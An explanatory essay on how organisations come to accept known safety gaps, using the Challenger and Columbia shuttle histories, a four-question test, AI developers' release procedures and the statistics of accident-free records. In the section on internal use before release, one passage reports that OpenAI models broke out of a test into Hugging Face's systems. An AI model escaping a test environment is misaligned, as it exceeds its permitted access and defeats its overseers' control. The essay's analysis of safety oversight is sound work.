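# Normalisation of known safety gaps under production pressure

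## What a known safety gap is and when accepting it becomes routine

Normalisation of deviance is a sociological term for how people in an organisation come to treat a departure from their own standard as acceptable, and then as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the term widely known in 1996 with her book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and safety specialists in medicine and other fields have since adopted it. It is now relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because they write many of their own safety rules and then judge whether a new model meets them while competitors are close behind.

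Challenger's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments. Engineers knew the seals had a problem. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they packed in heat-resistant putty and made further repairs, and the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In the hours before the launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

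### The terms

A known safety gap is a shortfall, identified by someone in the organisation, against a safety requirement or expectation, even an unwritten one. The person who identified it may not be the person who decides whether to accept it. An engineer can know about a weak seal for years while the manager who approves launches sees one line in a summary. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of work keeps warning signs from the people who decide, without anyone hiding them.

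Production pressure is pressure to deliver, from deadlines, budgets, competitors or customers, on people who must also keep the system safe. It is easier to allege than to measure. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is a plaintiff's allegation, and we would need internal records to show whether such pressure changed any particular decision.

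Accounts of normalisation of deviance differ in whether the term includes the causes. Columbia Magazine includes them, saying that deviations become ingrained through a mix of production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, uses the term only for a culture in which staff minimise, explain away or dismiss unwelcome test results. It treats schedule pressure and the scattering of knowledge across departments as separate causes. This narrower use is better for investigating a case because it leaves open whether pressure produced the drift. Vaughan herself emphasises, in a sentence the magazine quotes from her book, that mistakes "are socially organized and systematically produced". She meant that ordinary people doing their jobs in the expected way can together produce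 a disaster, with no single lapse to blame.

### Three things that look similar

Vaughan had gone looking for misconduct. The official report on the accident gave her the impression of "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind", as she told Columbia Magazine. Then she read the underlying documents in the National Archives and found that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for its decisions. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule for gain has a reason to hide it. In a normalised case, people think they are following the rules, and the records often support them. The two can look identical from outside, and Vaughan read the case as misconduct until she understood the language that NASA's managers used among themselves. Her mistake is a reason for caution in judging any company whose internal records no outsider has read.

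A safety gap that nobody has noticed has not been accepted. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs filters that should stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations that the company's contractors held with its models, about 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blog post on the company's disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. If that is right, nobody accepted the gap during those eleven months, and the remedy is better detection. Only what the company did after finding the gap can count as acceptance.

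Normalisation is hardest to distinguish from a reasoned decision to accept a risk. Anyone who runs a refinery, a hospital or an airline accepts some risk every day and is right to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new AI laws, gives a fair picture of what reasoned acceptance looks like on paper. If the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safeguards) is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is within that level, the company writes down why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Those conditions matter most, because a person who accepts a risk with reasons can say what would make the reasons fail. But a justification that was sound when written can stop being valid within a year, even though it is still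 on file.

### A test in four questions

So it helps to ask about the present state of the gap and to leave aside how carefully somebody decided the first time.

1. Does the organisation still record the gap as a gap?
2. Does someone with the authority to stop the work own it?
3. Is there a date or an event that forces a new decision?
4. Would new evidence change the answer?

Published records of known safety gaps can be incomplete. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page a list from October 2024 of ways it had fallen short of its own safety policy. One is that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so the scores may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic called the risk of a large understatement low and wrote that it was now tracking such gaps systematically. The entry records the gap but has no named owner or review date, though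 the company may well have both internally.

Whether any evidence would make the owner stop cannot be settled from the files, so it is best to ask the owner in advance which test result or event would do so. An owner who cannot name one has given permission without limits, even if the form appears to set some.

At an invented chemical depot, the alarm that warns of an overfull tank has failed its yearly test. The spare part is two weeks away, and a delivery is due on Monday. The site manager lets the filling go ahead provided that an operator stands at the tank and watches the gauge. Safety engineers call this a compensating measure, meaning a safeguard that covers a gap that is still open. She enters the failed alarm in the defect log under her own name, notes the date the part should arrive, and adds that filling stops if the gauge and the delivery meter disagree by more than two per cent.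 The risk she took may have been foolish, but the answer to all four questions is yes, so the gap has not been normalised.

Seven months later the part has still not come, because the supplier cancelled the order and nobody placed another. The depot started a new defect log for the new year and did not carry the entry over. The checklist for each shift now includes "watch gauge", and new operators assume this is the normal way to fill a tank. The manager has moved to another site. One night the gauge and the meter differ by four per cent, and the shift leader blames the meter, which is old. If asked why he is comfortable, he would point to sixty fillings without a spill. The depot now fails on every question, although nobody ever decided that it could do without an alarm.

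The test doesn't measure how dangerous a gap is. The tank was perhaps as likely to overflow in the first week as in the thirtieth. People can also fake the first three answers, for instance by moving the review date forward every month without looking at the alarm.

### How a large AI developer decides on a release

The developers of the most capable AI models have set out their procedures for accepting risk in frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards before development or release continues. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists what these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, arrangements for oversight and a way of updating the policy.

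OpenAI's procedure can serve as a worked example. The main source is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from that November, includes the same advisory group and board committee in its account of the process.

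OpenAI first tests what the model can do. Staff run automated evaluations on a version that almost never refuses a request, using the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They decide in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. Slower studies, which OpenAI calls deep dives, can follow, with experts trying to elicit harmful behaviour, laboratory work and outside evaluators. The results go into a Capabilities Report. The framework gives the testers no veto, but they can report a bad result, and any employee can raise a suspected violation through the company's channel for concerns. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which is behind this work, in July 2026, and OpenAI answered that the team remains.

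OpenAI then compares the results with its framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area it defines a High and a Critical threshold, both tied to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and the framework's guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It considers the scores but isn't bound by them, and its judgement can change within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it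 could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The advisory group then reviews a second document, the Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each path to harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose narrower access or stronger protection. It cannot stop a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair. The leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words has no ability to "filibuster".

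OpenAI's framework clearly assigns the go or no-go decision, and the acceptance of any residual risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That office is also responsible for the company's growth. It therefore faces production pressure while holding the authority to accept a safety gap, so protection against that conflict has to come from above it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the process, demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse those decisions, and nobody else in the procedure can overrule the chief executive. But the framework does not require the board's consent for a release, so the release goes ahead if the board does nothing.

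When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's safety tests and known weaknesses in a system card. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each area it tracks, its reasoning for the decision and, for models above the High threshold, the safeguards, with redactions where it considers them necessary. The card comes after the decision, so it cannot prevent the release, but it is often an outsider's first chance to see which gaps the company knew about when it went ahead.

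Anthropic arranges some of this differently. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. In the 2024 version, the capability report went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to the text quoted in the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since February 2026 the company has also published Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these add to a system card an estimate of overall risk, an estimate of marginal risk (how much the model adds to the danger that already exists) and the reasons for going ahead. Where a decision rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board, must both approve it. This is a stronger check than a power to reverse, because the decision cannot go ahead if either body does nothing.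 Under changes made in April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approves the reviewers. The company also says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

### Use inside the company before release

Developers test their models and use them internally well before public release. OpenAI's November 2026 account describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether the group sees them all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on a review before internal deployment, and it discloses an internal model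 that the company has no plans to release.

A gap can therefore do harm before a developer decides whether to release a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had these versions. Outsiders have few ways to learn which gaps a developer has accepted before release. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but they file these reports privately and the law sets no minimum for their content. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but they will not have to judge whether the plan is any good.

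## How each accepted flaw becomes the standard for the next decision

In her book on Challenger, Vaughan described NASA's repeated acceptance of O-ring damage as a cycle of five steps:

1. A sign of danger appears, such as a scorched seal.
2. Someone acknowledges it in an official act, for instance by opening a problem report.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Someone with authority accepts the risk in another official act.
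5. The shuttle launches.

The standard moves because a safe return becomes part of the evidence at the next review. The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the seals, but once NASA had accepted a shallow burn, engineers compared the next burn with that one. A slightly deeper burn needed only a slightly better argument, and nobody had to justify the total departure from the original design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, likens the engineers' record of past damage to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger departures. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article for wildland firefighters, calls the first acceptance the critical one because it set the precedent for the rest.

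### The O-ring joints from 1977 to 1985

The Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* gives the fullest account of the booster's seals. Crews assembled some of the joints between the booster's segments at the launch site, so these were called field joints. Another joint attached the nozzle. Each joint had a primary O-ring and a secondary O-ring behind it as a backup.

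In 1977, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch, though Thiokol's engineers had calculated that the pressure would squeeze it shut. This left the rings a wider gap to fill. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. He wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable", and he drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. At this stage the objectors were still judging the joint by the rules for designing seals. "We see no valid reason for not designing to accepted standards," they wrote in the 1978 memo. The Commission found no reply to either of the two memos.

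In November 1980, NASA put the joint on its list of critical items as Criticality 1R. The 1 meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R meant that the joint had a redundant part, the secondary ring. But according to the entry, nobody knew whether this ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned a primary O-ring for the first time. The erosion was 0.053 inches deep, the deepest ever found on a primary O-ring in a recovered field joint. Nobody raised it at any level of the review for the next flight, and Marshall gave it no number in its problem-tracking system. The acceptance that Vaughan thinks was decisive therefore left hardly any trace in the formal reviews.

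After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the backup ring. On 17 December they changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, meaning that its failure alone would kill the crew. The shuttle now breached a 1977 NASA rule that such systems must be able to survive a failure. On 28 March 1983, Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver, which is a recorded permission to proceed without meeting a stated requirement.

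The managers' beliefs changed less than the paperwork did. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme at the time, told the Commission that he had approved the waiver assuming the backup would work in most cases. When the chairman asked whether experience had shown this, Lunney said he knew of no experience that had.

In February 1984, NASA's flight 41-B came back with erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. It had calculated that a jet of gas could erode an O-ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and in a laboratory test a ring with 95 thousandths cut away had still sealed. Headquarters approved the next flight based on that margin of five thousandths, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The reviewers were now considering how much of the seal could burn and no longer questioned whether gas should reach it at all.

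Part of the damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two O-rings to make sure they sealed. The air also blew holes in the protective putty, and during launch hot gas shot through those holes. While the check used 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, only one field joint had a problem in the first nine flights. NASA raised the pressure to 200 starting with mission 41-B, and more than half of the later missions had erosion or gas leakage in a field joint. Thiokol and NASA knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because the putty could otherwise hide a ring that wasn't sealing. This was reasonable, but it led engineers to expect erosion, and each new burn seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

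The flight of January 1985 followed several freezing nights in Florida. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effects of heat. Thiokol warned that the next flight could behave the same way and called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". The matter reached headquarters as a single chart, which listed the risk as acceptable "because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review held after 41-B, so an earlier acceptance became the authority for this one. NASA had officially stopped classing the joint as redundant two years before.

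In June 1985, Thiokol found worse damage when it opened a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 171 thousandths of an inch. The secondary ring had held, but it too had eroded. Thiokol had calculated a maximum loss of 90 thousandths, assuming that the primary ring sealed, and a newer model had lowered that to 70, so the damage was well over twice the latest limit. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too. Mulloy replied that NASA had traced the failure to the old, weaker leak check, and that the higher pressure had since fixed the problem.

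Mulloy did treat the finding as serious, and in July 1985 he placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under a 1980 Marshall memo, such a constraint stayed in place until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Asked what a constraint meant, he told the Commission that his team had to show at each review whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". This condition was much easier to meet than the memo's, because it allowed the damage to happen again as long as it was no worse than before.

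In December 1985, while its task force was still looking for a fix, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." He understood that a Marshall director wanted old entries closed. On 23 January 1986, Marshall's staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error and that he had waived the constraint for Challenger as well. But because the problem was marked closed, the constraint did not come up as an open item in the review for the launch five days later.

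### Why the engineers kept recommending flight

Vaughan gives three causes, which reinforced one another. The first is the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers who assessed the boosters together. Their own analyses led them to a shared belief that the joint was safe, and they interpreted new evidence according to that belief. Vaughan distinguishes three kinds of signal the group received. Mixed signals were burns followed by good flights, as when two missions in late 1984 came back with undamaged rings. Weak signals were those that seemed unlikely to recur, such as the damage after the freezing nights of January 1985. Routine signals were frequent and expected, so they no longer caused alarm. By the middle of 1985, burns were appearing on almost every flight and had become routine in this sense.

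She is persuasive about the mixed and routine signals but less so about the cold. She writes that the engineers had no evidence at the time that temperature had caused the damage. Yet within weeks of that flight Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made gas leakage more likely. It then ran bench tests, reported in June, on how well a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. The ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F, when the engineers ended the test. The temperature signal was weak partly because the organisation did so little with this strong result.

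Vaughan uses "culture of production" to mean a workplace where schedule, cost and procedure are an ordinary part of good engineering. The shuttle had won its funding from Congress on the promise that it would largely pay for itself. Cost had shaped the booster from the start. In 1973 NASA chose Thiokol because it was the cheapest of four bidders, although NASA's evaluators had ranked it last on design and development. After the fourth flight the agency declared the shuttle operational, so it could no longer easily stop flying to run tests. The engineers knew without being told that the schedule mattered, and they needed hard numbers to interrupt it. A hunch about a seal wasn't enough. They also had a great many forms to fill in, and Vaughan thinks this gave false comfort, because people who had completed every procedure felt they had done everything possible for safety.

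Structural secrecy, her remaining cause, shows in the path that information took. Reviews began at Thiokol and moved up through Marshall and the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters. Mulloy took an 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage to a review at Marshall, and its conclusions included the effect of cold. By the time the analysis reached headquarters, it had shrunk to a single chart, and the Commission found no mention of temperature there. Some papers at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after its classification had changed to 1. The managers above Marshall apparently did not know of the July 1985 constraint. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told investigators that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup.

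Structural secrecy cannot explain everything. On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but also said it was safe to keep flying. The Commission concluded that the history they presented was detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch. The briefing's conclusions did not mention cold, but headquarters had the main facts from that day and let the flights continue.

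### Misconduct or conformity

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. The Commission found that they had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the panel, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". Vaughan, however, concluded that the disaster was a mistake and that the managers had followed the rules. Vaughan and the Commission disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as misconduct.

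Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's explanation that "rule violations were essential to misconduct, as I was defining it". She found that NASA's managers had "abided by every NASA launch decision rule", both in the years before the launch and on its eve. She also found that the Thiokol engineers who objected that night had been recommending flight for years.

The documents support Vaughan's account of the engineers and of the 1983 waiver, which was signed and sent to headquarters. Her claim that every launch decision rule was followed is too strong. NASA's reporting rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston, and it did not. The Commission could not find the July 1985 constraint, or any waiver of it, in the briefing papers for any flight review. Vaughan may not count the reporting rules as launch decision rules, but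 they governed what the people making launch decisions could know.

Her test is also easy for the managers to pass. NASA's rules allowed waivers, so a manager could depart from a safety requirement and still be following the rules. Compliance shows that a manager did not cheat, but the decision could still be unreasonable, and much of the Commission's criticism was about that.

The evidence on schedule pressure is mixed. Headquarters signed the 1983 waiver a week before a launch, and two NASA officials said in interviews that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection. In the case of Challenger, Vaughan argues that if managers had thought the cold was unsafe, they could have waited for that afternoon's launch window, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. She accepts that there was pressure, and says it affected everyone, including engineers, by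 setting how much proof a person needed before asking for a delay.

The main question is whether the people in charge understood what they were risking. The Columbia investigators rejected Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette as hindsight, because someone playing that game knows that death may be imminent. Their objection seems right for most of the O-ring history, but it fits the last six months before the Challenger accident badly. On 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his vice-president that a similar failure in a field joint would make success "a jump ball" and could cost lives. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the struggling task force with the word "HELP!" By December, Ebeling thought that Thiokol should ship no more motors. He told other members of the task force but, as he said to the Commission, "not to the right people".

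Critics often object that Vaughan's account excuses individuals, because nobody has to answer for a decision made by a culture. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) points out that several launches went ahead after Boisjoly had alerted management, and treats accepting risks once thought unacceptable as a serious ethical failing. The objection is strongest for decisions with a clear owner. Mulloy told the Commission that he had imposed the constraint himself and had "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' readiness. He was still responsible for the waivers, even if Vaughan's account explains why he found them reasonable. The Columbia investigators, who drew on Vaughan's ideas, held that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing people.

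### The foam on Columbia

The loss of the shuttle Columbia tested the argument about replacing people. By 2003, NASA had new leaders and had been making changes for seventeen years. On 16 January, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

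The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, whose heat-resistant tiles were so delicate in places that a thumbnail could mark them. But foam did hit the shuttle, and after the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reviewed the later flights and found that the tank had lost foam on most of them. The largest pieces included some from the bipod ramp, a hand-shaped wedge of foam near the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. The ramp had shed foam on about one flight in ten.

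NASA could formally declare such an event an In-Flight Anomaly, which required a named part of the organisation to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch.

| Flight | Damage | What NASA decided |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | Piece of ramp lost, 19 by 12 inches | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after repairs to the shuttle |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Five patches of foam lost, one reaching into the ramp | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes in the foam |
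| STS-50, June 1992 | Piece of ramp lost, 26 by 10 inches; largest area of tile damage so far | "Accepted flight risk" for one office, no safety issue for another |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Large area of damaged tiles | "In-family" |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch | "Out-of-family" at first, closed after nine test missions as an accepted risk |
| STS-112, October 2002 | Piece of ramp lost, 4 by 5 by 12 inches; dent in a booster's foam | No In-Flight Anomaly, only an "action" to find the cause |

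Under NASA's definitions, a problem was "in-family" if people had met, analysed and understood it before. Even performance outside the permitted limits could qualify if the programme approved it, so a breach of the design rules could become in-family by happening often enough. An "accepted risk" had to be known and understood, impossible to remove entirely, and unlikely to recur. Foam loss fitted that definition poorly, since it kept recurring and NASA did not know what caused it. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that a problem posed no threat at all, but managers used this label almost interchangeably with "accepted risk", so a danger they had accepted could be mistaken for a harmless problem.

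The design rule allowed no foam loss, but the 1997 case shows most clearly that NASA had come to judge damage against earlier flights instead. The damage was far above the usual amount, so NASA treated it as abnormal and spent nine missions trying out remedies. It closed the anomaly once foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the investigators noted was merely the level of earlier flights.

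The downgrade from anomaly to action after STS-112 meant that the foam loss did not have to be settled before the next launch. The tank project's report was due on 5 December 2002, after the planned date of the next flight, STS-113, and managers then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. At the review for STS-113, they accepted a case for flying that relied on past flights without serious damage and included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. The papers for the next review, Columbia's, did not mention the foam, and the programme's rules did not require open actions to be raised.

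The schedule probably influenced these choices. NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would launch a key section of the space station, Node 2, on 19 February 2004. By late summer 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in under sixteen months. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the investigators concluded from the evidence that the workers who reported it were right. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would have made the Node 2 date impossible to meet and kept a station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit.

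After Columbia's launch, engineers saw the foam strike on film and asked for Defense Department images of the wing. Managers refused and asked them to show a "mandatory need" for the images, but the engineers needed the images to show how bad the damage was. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said repeatedly that foam was a maintenance matter. In 1988, by contrast, when debris from a booster hit Atlantis, Mission Control had the crew inspect the shuttle with a camera on its robot arm. Columbia did not carry an arm on its last flight. Atlantis landed with 707 marks and one tile missing, and may have survived only because a thick aluminium plate lay under the missing tile.

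The O-ring and foam histories are similar, but the official classifications moved in opposite directions. NASA tightened the booster joint's rating from Criticality 1R to 1 in 1982, though a waiver cancelled the effect, while it relaxed the foam's classification itself. This sequence for the joint comes from documents in the Rogers Commission's account. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported the reverse, that NASA had lowered the joint from 1 to 1R before Challenger, and described the two histories as following identical paths.

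The board also found no record of mounting written warnings about foam like those booster engineers wrote before Challenger. This strengthens Vaughan's reading for the decisions before Columbia's launch, when hardly anyone in the programme was arguing against flying. It is a weaker defence of the managers once the shuttle was in orbit and their own engineers were asking for pictures.

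## What a record without accidents proves

NASA's managers defended flying with burned O-rings, and later with falling foam, by pointing to earlier flights that had returned safely. Those flights were some evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows roughly how much.

Suppose every use of a system has the same probability p of ending in disaster, and no use affects another. The chance of getting through one use without disaster is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ.

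### The 24 flights before Challenger

The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch and came back every time. If the true risk was one loss in 25 flights, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent, so a very dangerous shuttle could well have had the same record. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as NASA's management claimed, the chance was 99.98 per cent.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 2.7, so the 24 flights favoured the managers' estimate over one 4,000 times higher by only 2.7 to 1. Someone who had thought the higher estimate ten times as plausible as the managers' before the first flight should still have thought it almost four times as plausible after the 24th. The shuttle would have needed 74 flights without a loss for its record to favour the managers' estimate by 20 to 1.

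A clean record also limits how dangerous the shuttle could plausibly have been. Statisticians usually set this limit at the risk of loss per flight that would have given a clean record only a 5 per cent chance, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound. For 24 flights it is about 12 per cent, or a loss every eight or nine flights. For longer records, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of uses. Getting it down to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

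Even these modest conclusions assume that p stayed the same, and it didn't. Challenger lifted off in colder weather than any earlier flight. If, to use invented numbers, the joint failed in one of every 1,000 launches in mild weather and in half of launches near freezing, 24 mild launches would all go well about 98 per cent of the time, and nobody could learn from them how often the joint would fail in the cold.

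The stronger leak check that NASA used from the tenth flight on also changed the risk, so only the last 15 flights tested the joint as it was used on Challenger. For 15 flights, the upper bound rises to 18 per cent. The flights were also not independent, because each safe return affected how much damage reviewers would accept at the next review.

### Where the estimates came from

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

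Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. This included the early failures of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought that with special care over parts and inspection NASA might get below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. These rates are for a single rocket. The shuttle had two boosters, so 1 in 50 per rocket works out at 1 in 25 per flight, the figure used above. At 1 in 100 per rocket, the chance of 24 flights without a booster failure is 62 per cent.

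NASA officials objected that Ullian's figures came from rockets without crews. Because the shuttle carried people, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The objection was reasonable, since engineers do take more care with a crewed rocket, but Feynman had already allowed for that. His allowance cut the failure rate to half the rate for mature rockets, or a quarter of the overall rate. To reach the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the rate would have had to fall by a factor of thousands. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in all and lost two, about one flight in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

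Feynman's estimate for the shuttle's main engines shows a better way to use a record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, with perhaps 16 serious failures. Thirteen of these came in the first half of that time, so the engineers had apparently fixed many of the causes. Feynman guessed that there would still be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At about 500 seconds per mission, that meant a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the risk from known, unsolved problems. Engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management, again, 1 in 100,000.

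He could do this because the engines had failed in tests, where failures cost money but killed no one. The record of complete shuttle flights contained no losses to count, but it did contain burns. Feynman argued that if the real risk is fairly high, a reasonable number of trials will produce troubles and near failures that statistical methods can use. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, argues that a record of passes and failures can mislead because a programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a healthy one with a single unusual failure.

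Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sound joint shows gas damage on 1 flight in 100 and a fragile joint on 1 flight in 4. Damage is then 25 times as likely with the fragile joint, while a flight without damage is only about 1.3 times as likely with the sound one. One flight with a burned seal would be stronger evidence that the joint is fragile than eleven clean flights would be that it is sound. More than half of the missions since the tenth flight showed damage, and the managers counted them all as successes.

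Some officials even found the damage reassuring. On the January 1985 flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials wrote of "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared this with a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but some of the data points were twice as high as its curve, so a burn twice as deep as predicted would not have been unusual.

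### Lucky escapes and the people who judge them

Experiments suggest that people with no schedule to keep make much the same mistake as the NASA managers who misread the burns. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version of the story, escaped failure by luck in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

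Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses also change what people do, and found that people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often. In one experiment, all participants saw data on past failures and one group also read about near misses, according to the experiment screens published with the paper. In another task, students chose each day's operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. They earned money according to their results.

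Dillon and Tinsley found that Bayesian updating, which might have made this rational, did not explain it well. Someone updating in this way would treat a machine's survival of a storm as slight evidence of its strength, and perhaps lower their estimate of the danger. Participants felt safer after a near miss, although they had not necessarily lowered the probability they gave to failure. If that is right, a manager can quote the correct odds at a review and still act as if they were much better, and teaching him probability may not help much.

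In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, a set of four studies, Kirshner (2021) offers a different explanation, that people neglect the base rate (how often such things fail in general) because they focus on the details of the case. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit a flight review in which engineers spend hours on the depth of one burn and no time on Ullian's 2,900 rockets.

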